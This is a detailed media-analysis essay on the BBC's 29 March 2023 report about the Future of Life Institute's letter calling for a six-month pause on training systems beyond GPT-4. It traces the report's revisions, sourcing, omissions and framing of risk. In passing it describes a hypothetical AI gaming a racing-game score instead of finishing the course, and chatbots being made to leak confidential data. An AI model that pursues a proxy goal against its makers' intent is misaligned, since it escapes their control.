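# Chris Vallance's BBC report on the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

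## The letter and the BBC report

*Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* is a short online report by Chris Vallance, a BBC technology journalist, published by BBC News on 29 March 2023. It is about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI wanted AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than a thousand people had signed the letter by the time the BBC covered it.

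Barbados Today reposted an early version as *Advanced AI risk to humanity*, with the same date in its web address. The site kept the BBC's wording but used its own headline. In newsrooms, too, a reporter usually writes the text and an editor often writes the headline. BBC News also changed the report five times after publishing it. So although Vallance is the report's author, he may not have chosen every word, and an editor may have written the headline and later additions in particular.

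### The letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. It dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the newest version of the language model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A language model is a program that generates text, and GPT-4 could do so from prompts that included images. FLI staff drafted the letter. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), they consulted AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in the field, as well as the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

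Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that AI systems are becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It says that laboratories are racing to build stronger systems without planning in proportion to the stakes, and that nobody, including the builders, can reliably predict or control the results. It then asks four rhetorical questions, about propaganda, jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control, before arguing that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. It adds that this confidence must increase with the size of the potential effects.

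FLI then cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter's main request was therefore that all AI laboratories immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Training is the computation that produces a model, and running a finished model is a separate process, so ChatGPT and other products already on the market could have stayed in use. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

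During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols. At the same time, developers would work with policymakers on seven governance measures. FLI offered precedents for holding back a technology, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. In its FAQ, FLI also described how scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and how a conference at Asilomar in 1975 then prohibited some experiments and allowed others under set rules.

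The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or give a method for checking that a laboratory has stopped. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply above some threshold. It also conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its main hope was that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

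The letter gathered signatures quickly. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported over 1,100 by the night of Tuesday 28 March. Kahn (2023) gave the same figure in Fortune the next morning, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By Friday 31 March the count had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI's own copy of the letter shows 27,565 signatures on 5 May, and The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000 in September.

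The earliest signature counts may be unreliable because some of the names added in the first days were false. FLI had put the letter under embargo, but it reached social media early. FLI later said that it had improved its checks and that the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, an assurance that did not cover every name. This does not affect the BBC report, which gives no signature count and relies on the prominence of the people it names.

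### The report from top to bottom

The final version of the report has 27 short paragraphs. It opens by saying that "key figures in artificial intelligence" want the training of powerful systems suspended "amid fears of a threat to humanity", and the second paragraph adds their view that the race to develop AI is out of control. The third describes Musk as the chief of Twitter and one of those who want training "above a certain capacity" halted for at least six months. The report then lists Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and some researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as fellow signatories.

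The BBC report then gives background on OpenAI, GPT-4 and FLI. It introduces FLI with the institute's own mission statement and mentions that FLI listed Musk as an external adviser, but it doesn't cover FLI's funding. Two days later, Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. (Its story had first called the foundation the primary donor, and Reuters corrected this.)

The middle of the report is mostly about risk. It quotes FLI on an "out-of-control race", covers the warnings about misinformation and automation, and cites a recent forecast from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that millions of jobs could become automated. It then notes other experts' caution that the effect on the labour market is very hard to predict. The text under the subheading "Outsmarted and obsolete" includes the letter's question about non-human minds and, in the final version, comments from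 two professors, one who signed the letter and one who criticised it. A second subheading, "Slow down", introduces OpenAI. This part quotes a company blog post, notes that OpenAI had not commented publicly on the letter, and says BBC News had asked whether the firm backed the call. The report then returns to Musk, with one paragraph on his past with OpenAI and one on the use of AI in Tesla's driving functions.

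The BBC's choice of quotations from OpenAI's blog post is a little odd. Its report correctly describes the post as "quoted in the letter", but uses different sentences from the ones FLI quoted. The BBC chose a warning about "a misaligned superintelligent AGI" and a remark that developers would probably need to co-ordinate to slow down at critical moments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks; a misaligned one would pursue aims its makers did not intend.) FLI had used the passage on independent review and limits to computing power, because there a leading laboratory seemed to accept in principle much of what FLI was asking for. BBC readers see OpenAI's alarm and some support for slowing down eventually, but not FLI's argument that "at some point" had become "now", which was a large part of its case for acting in March 2023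 in particular.

The request itself, quoted from FLI and with GPT-4 as the threshold, appears in the 24th paragraph. The moratorium is in the 25th and the call for new regulators in the 26th. The last paragraph mentions recent proposals for regulating technology in the US, UK and EU, and ends by reporting that "the UK has ruled out a dedicated regulator for AI".

News reports conventionally put the most important matter first and whatever an editor could cut last. By that convention, the signatories and their fears rank above the action they wanted in this report. But the imbalance is smaller than the paragraph numbers suggest, because the third paragraph already mentions the six months and a limit, and the sixth connects the limit to GPT-4.

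### The demands compared

The table sets the letter's requests against the final text of the report.

| In the letter | In the BBC report |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yes, in FLI's words |
| The pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors | No |
| A government moratorium if a pause cannot be arranged quickly | Yes, in paraphrase |
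| Shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, as the work of the pause | No |
| AI development in general to continue | Not stated |
| Research to concentrate on making today's systems safer and more reliable | No |
| Governance: new regulators dedicated to AI | Yes, in FLI's words |
| Governance: oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | No |
| Governance: watermarks and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models | No |
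| Governance: a system of auditing and certification | No |
| Governance: liability for harm that AI causes | No |
| Governance: public funding for technical safety research | No |
| Governance: institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No |

The report was too short to cover everything in the letter, and the six governance measures it omits come from a single sentence. A general reader can understand the pause almost as well without knowing about watermarks or liability.

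The report's more serious omission is the safety protocols. Without them, the six-month pause looks arbitrary, and a sceptical reader could fairly ask what was supposed to be different by the autumn. FLI's answer, realistic or not, was that the protocols would be developed during the pause, and the report could have said so in a single clause.

The requirement that the pause be "public and verifiable" was also important. A laboratory that stops while its competitors carry on loses ground, and a promise that nobody can check gives those competitors little reason to stop too. Future of Life Institute (FLI) believed that the leading companies would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment from all of them would relieve that pressure. The BBC report mentions the race but leaves out the condition meant to address it. The condition was vague,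 since FLI had not explained who would verify the pause or how, and that weakness would have been worth mentioning too.

The report is mostly careful about the scope of the pause. The headline's "halt to AI training" has no threshold or time limit and covers far more than FLI wanted. The third paragraph corrects this with "above a certain capacity", a fair plain-language version of the threshold that makes clear less powerful systems would be exempt. The sixth paragraph is less precise. It says FLI wanted "development to be halted temporarily at that level", which a hurried reader could take as a stop to AI work more widely. FLI had expressly ruled out that reading, writing that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general" and wanted only a retreat from the race to ever-larger, unpredictable models. Reuters was less precise still in the opening of its 31 March story, which described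 the demand as "an urgent pause in research".

New regulators are the only governance measure from the letter that the report mentions, probably because the BBC had British news to set beside it. The UK government's plan, as the World Economic Forum (2023) summarised it that month, was for existing bodies to oversee AI, including the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, and the Human Rights Commission. Critics had told the BBC that this approach lacked statutory authority and left "significant gaps". The report mentions neither the plan nor the criticism. On its own, the report's statement that the government had "ruled out a dedicated regulator" can sound like a decision to leave AI unregulated, when the government had chosen to give the job to existing regulators. The statement is accurate, and it shows that a national government had already rejected one of FLI's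 demands, but readers had to make that connection themselves.

### What followed

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. In September, Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Guardian that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other", and that no company could pause alone. He still counted the letter a success, citing US Senate hearings with technology executives and the global AI safety summit that the UK government was convening that November.

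## Who was named and quoted, and when they were added

The final version of the BBC report names four people. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed the letter, but the report quotes neither. Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, both computer-science professors, comment on the letter, one in favour and one against. Both professors were missing from the text for most of its first day.

The table lists everyone whose views appear in the report, with the earliest archived version in which each has turned up.

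| Voice | Part in the report | Quoted? | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Headline, photograph and four of the 27 paragraphs | No | 1 |
| Steve Wozniak | Signatory, in one sentence | No | 1 |
| DeepMind researchers | Unnamed signatories, in the same sentence | No | 1 |
| FLI | Publisher of the letter | Yes, from the letter and its mission statement | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | Forecast about jobs | No | 1 |
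| "Other experts" | Unnamed, doubtful that anyone can predict the effect on jobs | No | 1 |
| OpenAI | Developer of GPT-4, asked for comment | Yes, from a blog post | 1 |
| Stuart Russell | Signatory, in three paragraphs | Yes, to BBC News | 3 |
| Arvind Narayanan | Critic, in one paragraph | Yes, from an online post | 3 |

Musk gets the most space, with four paragraphs about him. One reports that he wants a pause, and the other three cover his connections with FLI, OpenAI and Tesla. BBC News didn't give his reasons for signing.

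The report opens with "key figures in artificial intelligence", but the early versions named only Musk and Wozniak. The phrase fits Musk loosely, since he co-founded OpenAI, but Wozniak made his name in personal computers. The only AI scientists those versions mentioned among the signatories were unnamed DeepMind researchers. The BBC could have named signatories who fit the phrase better. Carrier Management (2023), a trade publication, named Russell alongside Musk and Wozniak in its opening sentence on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, who has won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, had also signed, but the BBC never mentioned him.

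The report doesn't quote anyone from FLI either, so nobody had to answer an obvious question such as who would check that the laboratories had stopped. It also gives no signature count, so readers can't tell whether a dozen people signed or a thousand.

### The archived revisions

The website News Sniffer (2010) monitors news sites, including BBC News, and saves successive versions of their articles. It counts five changes to Vallance's report, but only the comparisons of Version 1 with Version 2 and Version 2 with Version 3 were found.

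Version 1 of the BBC News text included neither Professor Russell nor Professor Narayanan. Version 2, about two hours later, added only a link line, "Is the world prepared for the coming AI storm?" About 20 hours after that, BBC News added Russell's three paragraphs, Narayanan's one and the subheading "Slow down". If Version 1 dates from the daytime of 29 March, BBC News added the professors on 30 March.

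These intervals are approximate because they measure the time between News Sniffer's detections. News Sniffer downloads articles periodically and stores a new version when it finds a change. An edit could have been live for a while before News Sniffer found it, and two edits between checks would look like one. So the BBC may have added Russell and Narayanan at different times, in either order.

Version 1 may not be the original text. News Sniffer numbers versions from 0 for The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023) and for an unrelated BBC story, *Elon Musk-led group makes $97.4bn bid for ChatGPT maker OpenAI*. If it did the same here, there was an earlier version, and its differences from Version 1 are unknown. The later changes matter less because the paragraphs in the BBC's current text match those in Version 3.

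Before the BBC added the professors, the text under "Outsmarted and obsolete" went straight from the letter's question about non-human minds to OpenAI's warning about a badly designed superintelligence. Readers on the first day therefore saw FLI's most speculative worry followed by what looked like support from a leading laboratory. The only doubt came from the unnamed experts, who were discussing employment forecasts, not the letter.

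Some readers saw only the early text, which the Barbados Today copy preserves, without Russell, Narayanan or the second subheading. The Sri Lankan magazine LMD reposted the BBC News report with the date 31 March and both professors in it. Whether readers of these copies saw a critic depended on which version the local site had picked up.

The BBC didn't explain the additions. News sites often publish a short story quickly and add reactions as they come in, and Russell's comments, which he gave to BBC News directly, fit that pattern. It's also possible that an editor noticed the lack of criticism, and the revisions don't show which explanation is right.

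### The two professors

The BBC introduced Russell as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, "and a signatory to the letter". He was also more involved in the letter than most signatories, since Future of Life Institute staff had consulted him on the draft.

As of March 2022, Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* listed Russell, along with Musk, on FLI's 14-person scientific advisory board, and a May 2023 copy of the article still lists both men as advisers. Wikipedia is a second-hand source, though it agrees with the BBC about Musk. The BBC told readers that Musk advised FLI but didn't mention that Russell, the only signatory it quoted, did too.

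Readers can already tell from the word "signatory" that Russell supports the letter, and his standing as an AI researcher doesn't depend on FLI. But they would probably assume he had only read the letter, agreed with it and signed it, whereas his comments are closer to a contributor's defence of his own work. The BBC's failure to spot his drafting role is partly excusable, because FLI published its FAQ on 31 March, probably after the BBC had added Russell to the report, but his advisory role was easier to find.

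Narayanan's case is different because his words come from a published post. The BBC's quotation about "speculative, futuristic risk" matches a sentence in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Narayanan wrote that post with Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, and it uses "we" throughout. The BBC linked the word "accused" to an outside page but didn't mention a post or a co-author in the text. A repost without the link wouldn't show where the quotation came from.

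Crediting a joint sentence to one of its two authors is a small fault, since Narayanan did endorse it, but it makes the opposition look slightly smaller because readers see one critic instead of two. The BBC could have avoided this by using a remark Narayanan made alone. In Fortune, Kahn quoted separate comments from Narayanan on Twitter, where he said he suspected the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate.

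The report also quotes Russell at greater length, using 50 of his words and 14 of Narayanan's. Russell could respond to the BBC's questions, whereas Narayanan's quote is one clause from a long argument, and he had no chance to say what he would do instead of a pause.

### Musk's interests

The report is fairly open about Musk's connections with FLI, OpenAI and Tesla.

Musk's history with OpenAI matters most for judging his motives, because the letter used OpenAI's newest model as its threshold. Kahn reported that Musk was OpenAI's biggest initial donor, broke with it in 2018, and later criticised it for launching a for-profit arm and taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. The BBC mentioned only his resignation "some years ago" and some critical tweets. Its readers could still work out that he had a grievance, but not how much money and history were involved.

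Some people suspected that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor. FLI's Max Tegmark told Reuters on 31 March that he found the accusation "quite hilarious". He said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The BBC reported neither the accusation nor the denial.

The Tesla paragraph is harder to interpret. It says only that the company's driving functions use AI, "like most similar systems", which might hint at hypocrisy or a commercial interest in the outcome. But FLI said that the pause affected only "a very small pool of actors". Driving software would probably have been outside the pause, and the report doesn't explain this.

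The BBC report's main omission is who funded FLI. On the first day, Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported in the Reuters story *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* that the Musk Foundation was FLI's primary funder, according to the European Union's transparency register. They also listed Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as funders. Reuters later issued a correction, so the BBC at least avoided an overstatement that other outlets repeated.

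Musk supported FLI almost from its beginning. Wikipedia's 2022 article records an initial donation of $10 million, made before FLI's first grants in 2015. According to FLI's *Finances* page, he funded the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI has had many other donors since, including the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021. Part of that gift serves as an endowment, according to a newer version of the page. Musk's donations therefore don't show that he controlled FLI in 2023, and they are consistent with Tegmark's denial.

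Still, the BBC disclosed Musk's advisory role at FLI but not his foundation's donation, which is a stronger connection. FLI's advisers also included the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, and a reader who knew that would not assume that an adviser had much influence. The BBC could have disclosed the donation by adding "and his foundation is a donor".

### The same story in other outlets

Nearly every newsroom made the same choices as the BBC, so it would be unfair to blame the BBC for them. *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development*, a summary by AllSides, which compares coverage across the political spectrum, found Musk's name in almost every headline. The Associated Press also named him in its headline, *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023).

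Other reporters quoted different supporters of the letter. Perrigo (2023) quoted two signatories in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, for Time: Gary Marcus, an author and AI commentator, and Simeon Campos, who ran the start-up SaferAI. Narayan and colleagues also quoted Marcus. For the opposing view, they quoted Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who wanted researchers to be more transparent and saw no need to "pull the handbrake".

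Kahn's story in Fortune changed in much the same way as the BBC's. It was published on 29 March, and later that day he added comments from Narayanan and two other critics, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the linguist Emily Bender, according to an update note.

| Outlet | First name in headline | Signatories interviewed | Critics of the letter | Musk's link with FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News, final text | Musk | Russell | Narayanan, added later | Adviser |
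| Time, Perrigo | Musk | Marcus, Campos | None | Not mentioned |
| Fortune, Kahn | Musk | None | Ng, Bender, Narayanan, added the same day | Not mentioned |
| The Guardian, first two archived versions | Musk | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Reuters, Narayan and colleagues | Musk | Marcus | Björklund | Funder |

Leading with Musk was common, and neither the BBC's report nor any of the other four stories in the table quotes him. The BBC's headline is unusual in describing him as an expert ("Elon Musk among experts"), while AP's "Musk, scientists" and Reuters' "Elon Musk and others" do not.

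The BBC's final text covered critics of the letter better than Time or the early Guardian versions did. The critics quoted in the Guardian were attacking the UK government's plans for AI regulation. The BBC's early text did worse than Reuters, and the BBC was slower than Fortune to fix the problem. Its choice of critic also narrowed the debate, because nobody in the report argues that a pause would itself do harm by delaying useful work. Ng thought a moratorium was "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping in education, health care and food. He also said that only governments could enforce one, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent.

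The BBC report did not name Bengio, and neither did Perrigo or The Guardian, though Kahn and the Reuters reporters did. Most of these outlets also left out the Musk Foundation's donations. Only the BBC gave no signature count; the other four all gave a figure of at least 1,000. The BBC also interviewed Russell, whom none of the others quoted, and was the only one of the five to mention that Musk advised FLI.

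### False signatures

Perrigo reported that the name of OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared briefly on the list, and that Time could not verify every signature. A spokesperson for the Future of Life Institute told Narayan and colleagues that Altman had not signed. The institute later described some of the false additions as malicious.

There is good evidence that the signatories named by the BBC did sign the letter. Russell spoke to BBC News as a signatory, which is the best confirmation available. Musk and Wozniak both appear near the top of FLI's list, where the institute vouched for the names. Tegmark also assumed Musk's support in his comments to Reuters.

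FLI acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with it completely, and Marcus told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". The BBC's second paragraph is less careful. It attributes a sentence FLI wrote to every signatory, saying that they "say the race to develop AI systems is out of control".

The DeepMind researchers are the hardest to check because the BBC report doesn't name them. Perrigo counted three on the list but didn't name them either. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's five founders, was a research scientist at DeepMind, so BBC readers couldn't tell whether the DeepMind signatories had no connection to FLI or included one of its founders.

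## How the report presented the risks

FLI expressed its main worries about AI as four questions. BBC News restated two as plain warnings, quoted one with a caveat and left one out.

| The letter's question | The BBC's treatment |
|---|---|
| "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" | A warning that AIs "could flood information channels with misinformation" |
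| "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" | A warning that AIs could "replace jobs with automation" |
| Should we develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? | Quoted in full, after the words "More speculatively" |
| "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | Omitted, though Stuart Russell raises a similar danger |

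FLI asked whether people should allow these things to happen and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. The BBC's paraphrase covers only what AI could do. It also mentions an unspecified number of jobs, whereas FLI referred to all jobs.

### "More speculatively"

The BBC didn't attribute this label to anyone, so it appears to be the reporter's own judgement. The label was reasonable in March 2023. Chatbots were already producing false statements, and economists were estimating how much work they could take over, but nobody had built anything like the minds FLI's question described. The word "more" also allows that the other warnings may be somewhat speculative.

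However, the end of all paid work is almost as remote as the arrival of minds that replace us. The BBC could state the jobs risk plainly partly because it had first narrowed the letter's claim.

The label also fits badly with the report's opening sentence, about "fears of a threat to humanity". Few readers would describe misinformation or job losses that way, so the opening must refer mainly to the kind of danger that the BBC calls speculative 13 paragraphs later. FLI did fear such a threat, and a fear can be news even when there is little evidence for it. But someone who read only the first few lines would have learned of the gravest risk and not of the BBC's doubts about it. FLI's own phrase, "profound risks to society and humanity", is broader, but the BBC didn't quote it until the seventh paragraph.

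The report barely mentions loss of control. It quotes FLI's complaint that nobody can "reliably control" the newest systems, but that concerns how software behaves, whereas FLI's question was about who runs civilisation. Only Russell, whose comments the BBC added after the first day, connects the two. He begins with more immediate dangers: disinformation that weakens democracy, the displacement of human skills, and plagiarism and demotivation in education. He then says that advanced AI may pose a "more general threat to human control over our civilization", and that sensible precautions are a small burden by comparison.

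Neither the BBC report nor FLI's letter explains how people might lose control. The usual argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what you want. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the example of a system told to maximise its score in a racing game. It might drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. This is harmless in a game, but a much more capable system with influence over the real world could pursue the wrong goal just as effectively, and its developers might not know in advance what it would do. A sentence on this would have helped BBC readers assess Russell's warning instead of having to take it on his authority.

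### The forecast about jobs

The BBC report cites outside research on only one of the risks, the threat to jobs. It mentions a Goldman Sachs forecast, which also expected higher productivity, and unnamed experts who found the effect on jobs very hard to predict.

The BBC had covered Goldman Sachs's forecast in a separate story, which the Ghanaian broadcaster Class FM reposted as *AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs*. The story reports the bank's estimate that AI could do a quarter of work tasks in the US and Europe, including 46% of administrative tasks but only 6% of construction tasks. The 300 million figure is the "equivalent" of that many full-time jobs, so it doesn't mean that 300 million people would lose their work. Goldman Sachs expected AI to assist more workers than it replaced. According to Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts*,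 the bank described most industries as only "partially exposed to automation". The BBC's phrase "millions of jobs could become automated" doesn't distinguish between jobs that AI would assist and jobs it would replace.

The unnamed experts are probably Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University and Torsten Bell of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank. Both told BBC News, for the story that Class FM reposted, that nobody could make firm predictions. But Frey said that satellite navigation and Uber had made knowledge of London's streets less valuable, and that established drivers' wages had fallen by around 10% as a result, although the number of drivers had not fallen. He expected generative AI to do something similar to creative work. The report on the letter included his uncertainty about job numbers but left out his warning about wages, which was closer to the present and easier to check.

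### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would have separated real risks from speculative ones differently. In their post for AI Snake Oil, they agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and effects on labour were among the main risks of AI. But they objected that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored a version that was already doing harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the Future of Life Institute's warning about misinformation to mean malicious propaganda campaigns. They replied that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread. Capable language models had been publicly available for some time, and they had seen no prominent campaigns that used them. They were more worried about people trusting AI output that happened to be wrong. For example, the technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice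 articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

They doubted that AI would make all jobs obsolete, and argued that GPT-4's results in professional exams were little evidence of how useful it was in practice. They saw the harm as a shift of power from workers to a few companies. Developers of image generators had used artists' work without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour.

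On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted long-term existential risk with security flaws. Users had already got nearly every chatbot to leak confidential details. Attackers might later hack AI assistants to make them reveal personal data or shut down systems, or even create worms that spread through language models. This is the weakest of their contrasts because much of the "real" harm was also a prediction in March 2023, although it was a nearer-term one that did not depend on more capable models.

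The BBC's quotation from Narayanan leaves out the words "in each case", which show that his criticism applies to all three risks. The BBC also placed it directly after Russell's remarks about human control and the long run. As a result, Narayanan seems to be dismissing only the distant dangers, perhaps in favour of the misinformation and job losses that the report states plainly. He had called FLI's versions of those speculative too. Because his word "speculative" echoes the BBC's "speculatively", he also appears to support a distinction between near and distant risks that he rejected.

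The BBC left out the rest of the argument too. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a pause would do nothing about models already in use, and that exaggerating AI's power would help the companies that sold it. They wanted governments to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection law. They also thought containing the technology was hopeless, since a compressed model could already run on a 2020 laptop. This last objection does not fully apply to FLI's proposal, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and so excluded the laptop model.

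The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied on 31 March, probably too late for the BBC's revisions. It said that AI of any capacity causes harms such as discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that present and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. This is a good answer to anyone who thought FLI didn't care about present harms, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that attention and political will are limited and that FLI's worries had already "diverted resources" from more pressing problems.

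### OpenAI's blog post

The BBC quoted a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) set out the company's plans on 24 February, 18 days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The BBC printed Altman's warning about a misaligned superintelligence and his remark about slowing down, whereas FLI quoted his sentence on independent review and limits to computing power.

The passage FLI quoted comes from the post's section on the short term, while both passages the BBC quoted come from its section on the long term. Altman made the remark about slowing down while discussing an AGI that might speed up its own development, whereas FLI quoted the post to argue about the next training run. With the BBC's selection, OpenAI still appears to agree with FLI, but about a more distant future.

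The BBC correctly introduced the post as "quoted in the letter", but a reader would naturally assume from this that FLI had quoted the line about superintelligence. The letter mentions superintelligence only in the title of a book in a footnote. In the final version of the report, the passage comes straight after Narayanan's complaint about "speculative, futuristic risk" and looks like an example of it. The BBC thus made FLI's case seem more futuristic than it was.

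### Researchers cited in the letter

The BBC quoted only part of the letter's first sentence. In the rest, FLI said that "extensive research" showed the risks and that leading laboratories acknowledged them. FLI cited 12 works for this research, some about future systems and some about existing ones. Two of them, the well-known large language model paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and a survey of risks by DeepMind researchers, also appear in the reading list at the end of Narayanan and Kapoor's post criticising the letter.

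Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter, and Bender called some of its claims "unhinged".

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had argued that existing AI could worsen existential dangers by disrupting society and politics. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI could affect decisions about nuclear war or climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. On this view, the BBC separates plain and speculative risks too sharply, since misinformation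 today could contribute to a catastrophe later.

FLI's Max Tegmark replied that a citation meant only that the researchers supported the sentence it was attached to. Citations normally work that way, but his reply doesn't fully answer Dori-Hacohen, because FLI's sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence" and her paper was largely about AI without it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating effects.

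### Why people signed

The BBC report opens by saying that the signatories as a group fear a threat to humanity. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of them what they feared. They emailed 143 early signatories, including nearly all of those connected with MIT, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories they interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but wanted to say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to alert regulators or give companies an excuse to be cautious. Many were most worried about misinformation, fraud,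 jobs or the power of large companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of low-paid content moderators, much as Narayanan and Kapoor were. A few, including the programmer James Koppel, put existential risk first.

The study was coursework, and about three quarters of the people emailed did not contribute. Those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations, so the findings can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories feared for humanity's survival. But they show that signing the letter was poor evidence of that fear. The BBC could have avoided the problem by attributing the fear to FLI.

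### Risk in other news coverage

The BBC published its report as news about AI was becoming more alarming. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, including the BBC's, and compared the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Björklund had earlier criticised the pause in Reuters' first story.

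Two annotators then read 400 sentences that contained words about danger. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences describing vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5%. Because the sentences were selected for words about danger, these percentages don't mean that most writing about AI was alarmist. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) examined 671 UK headlines from January to May 2023 and found a "complex and at times paradoxical portrayal" that also included the technology's promise.

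Existential risk is a small part of wider news coverage of AI's negative effects. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned such effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, including job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, and in 9.0% of the European articles. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the risks into categories and made a fair number of mistakes, but the gap is too large for those mistakes alone to explain. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that coverage of nearly every category of risk varied by country.

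By this standard, the body of the BBC report is fairly typical, since it covers misinformation and jobs. Its opening is unusual, partly because a reporter covering FLI's letter could hardly have left out existential risk.

### Do existential warnings distract people?

If Narayanan and Kapoor were right about distraction, an opening like the BBC's might make readers care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes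 were and how much those outcomes would matter. The third used all three measures.

The headlines about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they generally thought more likely. In the second experiment, however, participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

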